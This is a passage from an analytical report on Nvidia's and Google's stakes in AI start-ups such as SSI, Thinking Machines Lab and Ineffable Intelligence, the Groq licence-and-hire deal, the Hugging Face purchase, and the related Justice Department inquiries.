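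Sutskever called the plan a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform". If SSI keeps its existing machines and gets all its new capacity from Nvidia, TPUs will supply at most a tenth of its compute. Google's shareholding evidently didn't stop SSI from turning to Google's main competitor in chips. SSI may have preferred Nvidia's hardware, or Google's own frontier work, which comes first, may have left too few TPUs to spare. It is also possible that SSI would have stayed with TPUs if Nvidia hadn't offered it billions of dollars, and only in that case did the investment change which chips SSI uses.

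Nvidia also saw SSI's closely guarded research before it invested, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future systems. This access and collaboration could be valuable to a chip designer even if SSI never sells anything. Globes reported speculation that SSI's model can keep learning after training, and that such models might need fewer processors. If so, Nvidia would want to know before its competitors. But the access could worry SSI, because Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines. The companies haven't disclosed what Nvidia may do with what it learned.

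Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said in late August that the company's first language model was about a week away. Its release remains unconfirmed.

### Thinking Machines Lab: a shareholder and a landlord

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised about $2 billion that summer from investors including Nvidia and AMD. In October it released Tinker, a service that lets developers adapt open models to their own needs.

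Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), and anyone can download it. According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), the lab admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and aimed it at companies that want to customise a model. Several smaller versions have come out since.

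In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Nvidia made a "significant investment" in the lab at the same time, and the two companies agreed to design systems for training and running models on Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* reported that the companies declined to disclose the size of Nvidia's stake.

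Six weeks later the lab signed a larger contract with Google Cloud, which it already used. A source told TechCrunch that it was worth "single-digit billions" of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). The contract gives the lab access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. In early tests, the lab's training and serving ran twice as fast as on older technology (eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026)).

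Google rents computing power to Thinking Machines but has no known stake in it. Nvidia is a shareholder in the lab and also earns money from the Google contract, because the rented computers use Nvidia chips.

If Thinking Machines failed, Google would lose the remaining rent but could offer the machines to another customer. Nvidia would keep what Google had paid for the chips, but its shares in the lab could become worthless. If Thinking Machines instead became as valuable as OpenAI was in early 2026, Google would still get only the rent, while shares bought at a valuation of $45 billion would be worth nearly 19 times as much, before any dilution.

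Google and Nvidia could influence Thinking Machines Lab in different ways. Google controls when the machines become available and how well they run, and it sells models that compete with Inkling. Nvidia's shares probably give it little formal power, since Murati has a deciding vote on the board and the founders' shares carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. But Nvidia can decide whether to invest again, and the lab is likely to need that money.

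Renting a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips for $8 billion a year would use up Thinking Machines Lab's original $2 billion in three months. In September 2026 the lab was in talks to raise more. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first gave the sum as $1 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that an updated version of the story gave it as $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. Most other outlets had repeated the smaller figure by then.

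The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, which was briefing its own investors and had a strong incentive to present the lab favourably. In early November the lab was still preparing to raise the money, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

At a valuation of $40 billion before the investment, Nvidia's half would buy roughly 6% of the company. The whole round would pay for only eight or nine months of a full gigawatt. Thinking Machines will therefore have to increase its sales very quickly, install the chips slowly, or go back to investors within a year or two. It would be in a weak position to buy AMD's chips or TPUs if Nvidia supplied half the round.

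This assumes that the lab has to take the full gigawatt. OpenAI's much larger agreement with Nvidia was only a letter of intent, and Thinking Machines hasn't said whether its commitment is binding. It also hasn't named the company that will host the Vera Rubin systems. If Google hosts them, the lab will depend on a single provider for most of its compute.

### Ineffable Intelligence: Google backs a former employee

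David Silver spent more than a decade at DeepMind, where he led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. He specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At Ineffable Intelligence, in London, he wants to build a "superlearner" that gains knowledge from its own experience instead of human data.

In April 2026, a few months after its founding, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first major funding). The venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion including the new money (Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026)). The new investors therefore bought just under 22% of the company.

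Google invested an undisclosed amount in the round, and its law firm, Ashurst, announced that it had advised on the investment. Muvija M, writing for Reuters, named Nvidia as another investor. Quartz (2026), citing The Next Web, reported that Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million, which would be almost a quarter of the round and about 5% of the company. Britain's public investors also took part, but the British Business Bank's $20 million was less than a tenth of Nvidia's reported contribution.

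Seven weeks later Ineffable chose Google as its "preferred cloud partner". Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) promised the lab one of the largest clusters of A5X, Google's cloud machines with Vera Rubin chips. Silver said the lab had compared providers and found Google the best fit for reinforcement learning. The partners didn't give a price or duration, or say whether Ineffable can also use other clouds, though "preferred" suggests it can.

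Google both owns shares in Ineffable and rents computing power to it, whereas it does not do both at Thinking Machines. It is supplying Ineffable with Nvidia chips, even though Ineffable's founder spent years at Google, which makes TPUs. Google presumably didn't require Ineffable to use TPUs as a condition of investing, and may have preferred to save them for Gemini. Google will pay Nvidia for the machines and charge Ineffable rent, which Ineffable may pay partly with money that Google and Nvidia invested in it.

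The investment also lets Google share in the profits if Silver's approach works, even though he has left the company. Google will get only a fraction of what it would have earned if he had made the same discovery at DeepMind.

### Did the money attract researchers and keep them?

Nvidia's and Google's investments didn't directly cause the founders to leave their old jobs. Sutskever had been running SSI for almost a year when the two companies invested, and Murati and Silver had also left before their first funding rounds. The founders may have expected such money to be available, but venture firms were keen to back all three, so they could probably have left without it.

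The money was more useful for hiring other people. Researchers who leave Google or OpenAI give up access to huge amounts of compute, and few start-ups can offer a replacement. SSI's plan for hundreds of GPUs per employee gives them a strong reason to join a company with no product. In September 2026 Ineffable named six additional "cofounders", hired from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish (Kahn, 2026). Google had thus helped finance a company that recruited from its own lab. Flying Fish was also an investor in Ineffable, according to UKTN (2026).

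Keeping people has been harder, above all at Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered several of its researchers large pay packages, and all of them declined, as Palazzolo reported. By October that had changed:

| Who left | Lab | Destination | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive | SSI | Meta | Summer 2025 |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder | Thinking Machines | Meta | October 2025 |
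| Barret Zoph, co-founder and technology chief | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | January 2026 |
| Luke Metz, co-founder | Thinking Machines | OpenAI, then Meta in August | January 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz, researcher | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | January 2026 |
| Joshua Gross, founding engineer | Thinking Machines | Meta | March 2026 |

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, described the January departures as a sign of how fierce the competition for AI researchers had become. Money wasn't the only cause, as Murati had dismissed Zoph, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI, and a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation came into doubt. MediaPost's *Meta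 Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported Metz's later move to Meta, which shows that OpenAI had trouble keeping people too.

By April, five members of the founding group had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). It also reported that Meta had offered about $1 billion for the whole lab before recruiting its staff one by one, and that Tulloch's package was worth $1.5 billion over six years. It is hard to believe both figures, since Meta would have offered more for one employee than for the whole lab, which investors had valued at $12 billion. SSI also turned down an offer from Meta, according to Globes.

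By May, 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to a Business Insider review of LinkedIn profiles that newscontroller (2026) reposted. The article linked the timing partly to vesting, the process by which employees earn their shares over several years. Many start-ups release the first portion after a year, so employees have more reason to stay until then than afterwards.

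A researcher promised 0.5% of Thinking Machines over four years would receive shares worth $60 million at a $12 billion valuation. Of that, $15 million would vest in the first year, so a researcher who left after that year would give up $45 million. The American Bazaar reported that Meta and OpenAI made some founding members offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is not surprising that several accepted.

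A new round at $40 billion would raise the value of the researcher's unvested shares to $150 million, before dilution. Nvidia's investment could therefore help Thinking Machines keep staff even if the company spends all of it on chips. This depends on employees believing the valuation, because they usually can't sell shares in a private company whenever they like.

The lab also hired many more people than it lost, growing from about 30 staff to 120 by March 2026 and more than 150 by May. A person close to the company told Axios that more people were joining from top labs than leaving for rivals. But headcount is weak evidence of whether the newcomers can replace three co-founders. Ineffable has no known departures, though it is too new for that to mean much.

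Nvidia has little reason to prevent these moves. When Zoph and Metz joined OpenAI, they left one company Nvidia had invested in for another. Google owns shares in neither company, and the best-known people to leave the three labs joined companies whose models compete with its Gemini.

### New competitors or captive customers?

These investments may increase competition between AI models by funding labs that could not otherwise have bought enough compute to compete. They may also weaken competition between chipmakers, because they could tie these future AI competitors to the chips of companies that already dominate.

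The case that Nvidia and Google created new competitors is weakest for Ineffable. Venture firms led its round, and it would probably have raised most of the money without the two companies. The case looks stronger for SSI and Thinking Machines in 2026, when their plans required more money than venture firms usually provide. If Nvidia dropped out of the Thinking Machines round, Accel and the others would have to find another $2.5 billion to $3 billion or accept a much smaller round.

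Money also isn't enough to secure chips when they are scarce. SSI, with about 50 employees, is getting the same generation of systems that OpenAI is deploying. A small lab without Nvidia's backing might have had to wait longer for them. Earlier access would make SSI a stronger competitor, but if Nvidia can't produce more chips, another customer has to wait instead. Nvidia would then be choosing which labs can compete.

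Thinking Machines has already added some competition. Several news outlets described Inkling as the leading open model from outside China, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma. Nvidia evidently didn't use its stake to protect Nemotron, perhaps because it earns far more from chips than from models. But Inkling came out before the Vera Rubin systems were due, and Thinking Machines built it partly on the designs and output of Chinese open models. Inkling is therefore not evidence that a new lab needs a gigawatt to compete.

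However, all three labs are now preparing for the same Nvidia system. This alone doesn't prove that the investments tied them to it, since Nvidia had more than 80% of the AI chip market in 2025 and most new labs would have chosen its chips anyway. SSI gives the strongest reason to suspect that investment played a part, because it had mainly been using Google's TPUs. Its move is also evidence that labs can change chips, at least while they are small and have no customers to disrupt. Thinking Machines will find changing harder because it is designing its systems around Nvidia's chips and already sells a service that runs on them.

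Thinking Machines and Ineffable already rent computing power from Google's cloud, so they could later rent TPUs there without moving their data or signing up with a new provider. They would then depend less on Nvidia and more on Google, which competes with them directly. Thinking Machines already uses Google's storage and database services and its software for managing large groups of machines.

A long spending commitment could bind a lab more tightly than software. Suppose another company's chips could do the work of a gigawatt of Nvidia's for 20% less. Switching would save $1.6 billion a year, so a lab could quickly recover $1 billion spent on rewriting its software. If it still owed $8 billion a year for the old chips, switching would make no sense until the contract ended. The answer therefore depends on terms that the companies have mostly kept secret:

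| Contract term | What would suggest a tie | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of chips | The lab must use Nvidia for all or most of its work | No exclusivity terms disclosed for any of the three |
| Timing of the investment | Nvidia pays only as the lab installs its chips | Undisclosed, though Nvidia announced shares and chips together in two cases |
| Minimum spending | The lab pays for capacity it doesn't use | "At least one gigawatt" for Thinking Machines; whether this is binding is undisclosed |
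| Length and exit | The lab can't leave for many years | "Multi-year" for Thinking Machines and "long-term" for SSI; exit terms undisclosed |
| Form of payment | The investor provides cloud credits instead of cash | Undisclosed |
| Price and delivery | The lab loses a discount or its place in the queue if it buys elsewhere | Undisclosed, apart from target dates |
| Rights over a sale or new investors | Nvidia or Google can block a deal with a competitor | Undisclosed |
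| Use of research | The investor can use the lab's ideas in its own products | Nvidia saw SSI's research; any limits are undisclosed |

The most useful details would be which chips SSI can buy and when it receives Nvidia's money. If SSI received the money at once and can spend it on TPUs, Nvidia has only financed a new lab. If the money comes in stages as SSI installs Vera Rubin systems, the investment also ties SSI to Nvidia's chips. Thinking Machines' contract is worth checking for the same terms, particularly if Nvidia provides half of the next round.

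Until they list their shares, as Anthropic did, the three labs don't have to publish these contracts, and their next chip orders will be the best available evidence of the terms. An SSI order for more TPUs, for example, would suggest that it has no exclusive deal with Nvidia.

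## Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face: licensing, hiring and buying outright

Nvidia has used two other kinds of deal to get the staff and technology that a minority stake doesn't secure. In December 2025 it licensed the chip designer Groq's technology and hired most of Groq's staff. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A minority shareholder can't make employees stay, and it can't use the company's technology in its own products without a separate contract. Nvidia's shares in Thinking Machines Lab, for example, didn't stop two of the lab's co-founders from leaving for OpenAI.

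### Why Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's

Jonathan Ross, who had helped create Google's TPU, founded Groq in 2016. (The company has no connection with xAI's Grok.) Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), runs finished models instead of training them.

A language model writes an answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For every piece, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, which in a GPU sits in separate chips next to the processor. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 7 terabytes a second, reading the whole model takes a hundredth of a second, so a single user gets at most about 100 pieces a second, however fast the processor can calculate. A GPU can serve many users with each reading, which lowers the cost of each answer but doesn't speed it up.

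Groq stores the parameters in memory on the processor itself, which is far faster to read but small. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) gives its size as hundreds of megabytes per chip. At 250 megabytes per chip, the same model would need 280 chips. Groq's approach therefore suits uses where people will pay for speed, such as voice assistants or coding agents that work through hundreds of steps, much better than uses where they want the cheapest answer. The design also doesn't use the high-bandwidth memory that GPUs need, so Groq didn't have to compete with Nvidia for it.

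Nvidia dominates training but faces heated competition in inference from AMD and several start-ups, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Licences Groq Chip Technology to Accelerate AI Inference Push*. One reason is that CUDA protects Nvidia less in inference. Groq rented out its chips through a service called GroqCloud, whose customers sent questions to a model and got answers back. They never had to program the chips, so it mattered little to them that the chips couldn't run CUDA.

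Huang had strongly claimed that Nvidia's own systems were economical for inference. Karl Freund, a chip analyst quoted by Fortune (2025), suspected that customers were less convinced of this than Nvidia had hoped, or that Nvidia saw value in the on-chip memory used by Groq and another start-up, D-Matrix.

### What Nvidia got for $17 billion

On December 24, 2025, Groq announced a non-exclusive licence to Nvidia, so it can license the same technology to others. Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that about 90% of Groq's employees were moving. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to build Groq's chip design into its own future products.

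The initial $20 billion figure for Nvidia's Groq deal came from Alex Davis, the head of an investment firm that owned part of Groq (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025)). But NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year.

Nvidia's $17 billion already includes the deferred payment, so the payment schedule doesn't explain why it is lower than the $20 billion figure. Axios reported that Groq's shareholders would get about 85% of their money at once and the rest during 2026. 85% of $20 billion is $17 billion, but that would cover only the initial payment.

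Employee shares are the more likely explanation. Employees who moved to Nvidia got cash for the Groq shares they had already earned. For the shares they hadn't yet earned, they receive Nvidia stock over time, based on a $20 billion valuation of Groq. Accountants generally treat stock that people earn by staying in a job as pay for future work, so it wouldn't count towards the purchase price. Unearned shares would explain the gap if they made up about 15% of Groq, which is plausible for a start-up. This is an inference, because Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, reporting for The Information, couldn't establish whether the $20 billion also included later payments tied to performance milestones.

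On either figure, Nvidia paid far more than the $6.9 billion that investors had valued all of Groq at a few months earlier, yet it bought none of Groq's shares, existing products or customer contracts.

In its accounts, Nvidia valued the licensed technology at $2.5 billion, based on what recreating it would cost. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer can't assign to any particular asset. Nvidia attributed this goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology.

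Companies normally record goodwill only when they acquire a business, not when they buy a licence or hire staff. So for accounting purposes, Nvidia treated the deal much as it would a takeover. That makes it harder to present the licence and the hiring as unrelated transactions, though it doesn't settle the legal question, because accounting rules and merger law define a business differently.

Groq kept its name, its cloud service and its right to license the LPU to others. Its former finance chief, Simon Edwards, became chief executive. AMD could in principle get the same licence, but Nvidia now employs most of the engineers who know how to improve the design. Nvidia's payment was due to go to Groq's shareholders, so little of it may be left to develop another chip. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, wrote that the non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition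 alive" (CNBC's *Nvidia-Groq deal is structured to keep ‘fiction of competition alive’*).

### The inquiry into how Nvidia structured the deal

The US Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after the announcement, but The New York Times first made it public on September 9, 2026. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information and wanted to know whether the company had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia replied that Groq's story was "a prime example of the American system working as designed", to the benefit of innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers.

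In a March letter to Huang, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) had also written that the deal appeared to be structured to evade scrutiny. They called Groq a competitor of Nvidia and asked for more information about the deal's terms.

Nvidia had reason to expect opposition from regulators if it tried to buy Groq outright, because it had abandoned its purchase of the British chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. A non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring, by contrast, normally need no merger filing. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that Nvidia defended the deal's outcome in its statement but didn't answer the question about its structure. Stanciuc also notes that the Justice Department may struggle to prove its case, because a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of a company.

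The department does have an argument, though, because US filing rules let the agencies disregard a structure that companies chose in order to avoid a filing and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. Britain's CMA took a similar approach in 2024, when it decided that Microsoft had in effect merged with the AI company Inflection by hiring most of its team and licensing its technology. The CMA cleared the deal because it expected no substantial harm to competition.

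Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to file was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or $19 million for a full year. That is about 0.1% of what Nvidia paid, so the fine alone wouldn't discourage companies from using the same structure.

Nvidia may have wanted the deal for a fast inference chip and a team that could build the next one. It may also have wanted to remove a competitor before it grew. The price fits both explanations. If competition from Groq had eventually forced Nvidia to cut its data-centre prices by 3%, it would have lost $3.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that rate, avoiding the cut would pay for the deal in just over five quarters.

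The deal may also encourage new competitors. D-Matrix had recently raised $275 million at a valuation of $2 billion, and Freund expected a much higher valuation in its next round because of the price Nvidia paid for Groq's technology. Investors are more willing to fund a challenger if a large company might pay three times its valuation. But if that large company is the one being challenged, and it takes over each promising team, customers don't get the added competition.

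### Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf

Google had already used this structure twice. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters. In August 2024 Google hired them back, along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology. The Wall Street Journal put the cost at $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

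Most of Character.AI's employees stayed and kept the app running, but the company stopped building its own largest models and relied more on other developers' models. Customers therefore lost an independent developer of large models. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a merger review. The department hadn't accused Google of wrongdoing.

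OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed in July 2025, reportedly in part because Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology under its contract with OpenAI. If so, Microsoft's contractual rights helped prevent the acquisition even though Microsoft had no vote on it.

Google acted at once, paying $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology without taking any shares in the company. It also hired chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and a group of researchers, about 40 people in all.

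Many of the other employees had expected to share in a $3 billion sale, and those who had joined recently stood to get little or nothing from Google's payment. Three days later another AI coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and the customer contracts, and promised that every remaining employee would benefit financially. Within about three weeks Cognition had dismissed 30 of them and offered the other 200 or so money to leave.

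| | Character.AI | Windsurf | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and date | Google, August 2024 | Google, July 2025 | Nvidia, December 2025 |
| Reported price | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $17 billion, plus Nvidia stock for employees |
| Who moved | Both founders and about 30 others | Chief executive, a co-founder and researchers, about 40 people | Founder, president and about 90% of employees |
| Licence | Non-exclusive, language-model technology | Non-exclusive, some of its technology | Non-exclusive, chip technology |
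| What was left | An app with most of its employees | A product and sales team, which Cognition bought | A cloud service with about a tenth of its employees |
| Justice Department inquiry | Reported in May 2025 | None known | Reported in September 2026 |

The Groq deal comes closest to a merger because Nvidia hired nearly all of Groq's employees. Google hired about a quarter of Character.AI's employees and a sixth of Windsurf's, and Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf. Groq also competed directly with Nvidia in Nvidia's strongest market, whereas Google was one of many companies selling chatbots and coding tools.

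### Why a chipmaker would want Hugging Face

Developers who want to use an open model usually start at Hugging Face. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test and adapt them. Hugging Face also maintains popular software libraries for loading and running models.

These libraries affect which chips people buy. An open model doesn't automatically run well on every processor, so somebody has to adapt and test the code for each kind. Hugging Face has done this work with Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. If a popular new model ran smoothly on Nvidia's GPUs on the day of its release but on AMD's chips only three months later, developers in a hurry would rent Nvidia's. Hugging Face could also steer developers to Nvidia, without blocking its competitors, by listing it first among the places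 to run a model.

Owning Hugging Face would also let Nvidia see which models are gaining users. Companies keep unreleased models in private areas of the site. A competing chipmaker may have to share technical details with Hugging Face before announcing its next processor if it wants the chip to work with the site's libraries at launch.

Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, including about $11.9 billion for the company and up to $1.0 billion in shares to keep its employees, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year, so the total price is about 86 times annual revenue. Estrada (2026) concluded that Nvidia was paying more for Hugging Face's position in open-source AI than for its current business.

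That position would justify the price even if it increased Nvidia's chip sales only slightly. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would recover $12.93 billion from about $17 billion of additional chip revenue, which is 4% of one year's data-centre revenue at the October rate. The extra sales could come without unfair steering. If a better-funded Hugging Face led more companies to run open models, those companies would need more chips, and many would choose Nvidia's anyway. Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on labs such as OpenAI and Google, which design chips of their own.

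An executive at S&P Global told Axios that Hugging Face probably needed "deeper pockets" to grow (Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026)). But Salesforce, a business-software company, reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face first, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Salesforce doesn't sell AI chips, so it could have provided the money without Nvidia's conflict of interest.

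The chipmakers AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia all invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round, in 2023, as did Google. Because these rivals each held a small stake, none of them could easily use the site against the others. In the sale, Nvidia would buy the other chipmakers' shares and gain sole control.

### What Nvidia's promise covers

Huang promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting several clouds and several kinds of chip, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. He also wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached him about a sale. Delangue had earlier said that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI", according to HotHardware's *It's Official*.

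The promise rules out the crudest abuse, a requirement to use Nvidia's chips, but leaves room for less visible favouritism, such as adapting new models to Nvidia's chips first or ranking its Nemotron models above similar ones. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models, so it would be running a site that hosts both its own models and its competitors'.

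As an independent company, Hugging Face had a strong reason to stay neutral, because customers who stopped trusting it would leave. That reason becomes much weaker under Nvidia's ownership. If favouring Nvidia's chips cost Hugging Face half its revenue, or $75 million a year, Nvidia would make up the loss by selling another $100 million of chips, which is about two hours of revenue for its data-centre business.

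The risk of developers leaving could restrain Nvidia. Anyone can copy an open model to another site, and Hugging Face would be of little use to a chipmaker without its community. But it would be harder to move the libraries and the links between projects, or to change the habits of 18 million people, so developers might tolerate favouritism unless it was blatant.

### The Justice Department's questions

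On October 28, 2026, Reuters reported that Justice Department officials were asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, but CNBC separately confirmed that there was an inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

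The review was at an early stage. The department had not publicly challenged the purchase or issued a second request, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. A second request is a demand for far more documents, and the companies can't complete the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has ended. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department declined to comment on the case but told reporters that it would keep prioritizing the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The department may have been hinting that it won't oppose the purchase, or it may only have been repeating a slogan.

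### The older inquiry into Nvidia's sales practices

The questions about Groq and Hugging Face run alongside a broader investigation that began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. Stan reports that it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies, and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. The department hasn't said which of Nvidia's minority investments it is examining. French authorities are also investigating Nvidia.

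*报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, 鲍's Chinese summary of the Reuters report, adds that officials have examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their chips, and SchedMD, which maintains open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep SchedMD's software open and has made a similar promise about Hugging Face. Knowing whether SchedMD still treats AMD's customers equally would help in judging how far to trust the newer promise.

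Officials are also exploring whether Nvidia offered customers a larger allocation of chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too. Such an offer could be effective in a shortage. Suppose a cloud company wants 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia offers it 80,000, or all 100,000 if it also buys Nvidia's networking equipment. If each extra GPU would earn the cloud company $5,000 in profit, the larger allocation is worth $100 million. The company would accept the offer even if a competitor's networking equipment were $90 million cheaper. Nvidia would lose no GPU sales if the company refused, because another customer would buy the remaining 20,000.

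If Nvidia did sell Groq processors this way, the licence deal would have harmed competition by removing Groq as an independent rival and by making it harder for start-ups such as D-Matrix to sell a better inference chip.

Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with the suspicion but don't confirm it. Its networking revenue rose 142%, from $13.0 billion to $31.4 billion, in the financial year that ended in January 2026, while its processor revenue rose 59%. This could have happened because Nvidia forced customers to take its networking equipment, or because customers preferred its newer systems, in which dozens of GPUs work as one machine and need much more equipment to connect them. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to see the offers Nvidia's sales staff made and evidence of what happened to customers who refused.

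An investigation isn't proof of wrongdoing, and this one has not led to a lawsuit in the time since it began.

### Three ways to get at a start-up's people and technology

A minority stake can be a first step towards buying a company outright, and the shareholder may know far more about the company than a competing bidder does. Nvidia owned a small part of Hugging Face before it agreed to buy the rest. Stan reports that Nvidia has also discussed either taking over Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs, or making a bigger investment in it.

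The forms also differ in speed. Nvidia announced the Groq deal on Christmas Eve and had paid $13 billion by the time its financial year ended a month later. The Hugging Face purchase will take at least four months to complete after its announcement, and perhaps ten. A new generation of chips arrives about once a year, so that delay is a real disadvantage and gives companies a legitimate reason to prefer the faster route.

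But the faster route also gives authorities less chance to act in time. A minority stake usually leaves the start-up competing, and a full purchase ends its independence only after a review. A deal like Groq's can end most of the competition from a start-up before any authority has examined the deal. By the time investigators reach a conclusion, the start-up's engineers will have spent a year or more on the buyer's products, and no court can order them to return to their old employer.

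| | Minority stake | Licence-and-hire deal | Full purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nvidia in OpenAI | Nvidia and Groq | Nvidia and Hugging Face |
| What the buyer gets | A share of the profits, sometimes votes, information or a supply contract | Key people and the right to use the technology | The whole company, including its products, customers, data and liabilities |
| What the start-up keeps | Its staff, its technology and usually control of its decisions | Its name, its products and the right to license to others, but few of the people who built the technology | No independence, beyond what the buyer promises or a settlement requires |
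| What happens to competition | The start-up keeps competing, perhaps less freely | The start-up may survive but competes much less | The buyer decides whether its products still compete |
| US filing before the deal | Only for voting shares above a set value, with exceptions | Usually none for a non-exclusive licence and hiring | Required for large deals, followed by a waiting period |
| Later review | Authorities can challenge the stake if they can show likely harm | Authorities can investigate whether the deal was really a merger, but can hardly reverse the hiring | Authorities can sue to block the deal before it closes, and can still challenge it later |

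## How many companies and how much computing power the two firms are tied to

The deals described so far attracted attention because the sums were very large or the founders were famous, so they may not be typical of how Google and Nvidia invest. Data on their whole portfolios shows that the two firms invest very differently. Most of Google's investments are small, and many involve no shares. About half of Nvidia's portfolio seems to be in frontier labs.

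### Google's 5,899 investments

The most complete count of Google's investments is in *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025), which argues for much tougher enforcement against Google. Blankertz works for Rebalance Now, a Berlin group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The paper uses PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals, to compare Google with Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and includes every subsidiary that PitchBook lists as having made an investment.

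PitchBook typically records a deal as an acquisition if the companies report it as a merger, which means that control has changed hands. It records minority-stake purchases, grants and support in kind as investments. Support in kind includes places in accelerators, which offer start-ups mentoring, office space or money, often in exchange for shares. Many start-ups in Google's programmes receive help such as free cloud credits without giving up shares.

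In 2010 Google made 34 acquisitions and 20 investments. In 2022 it made 743 investments, its highest number so far, and it has made more than 600 a year since. Its acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024. In every year from 2018, Google made more investments than the other four companies combined.

| Company | Investments with a known date | Undated | Total through 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
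| Google | 5,118 | 781 | 5,899 |
| Microsoft | 1,965 | 281 | 2,246 |
| Amazon | 1,018 | 78 | 1,096 |
| Meta | 238 | 29 | 267 |
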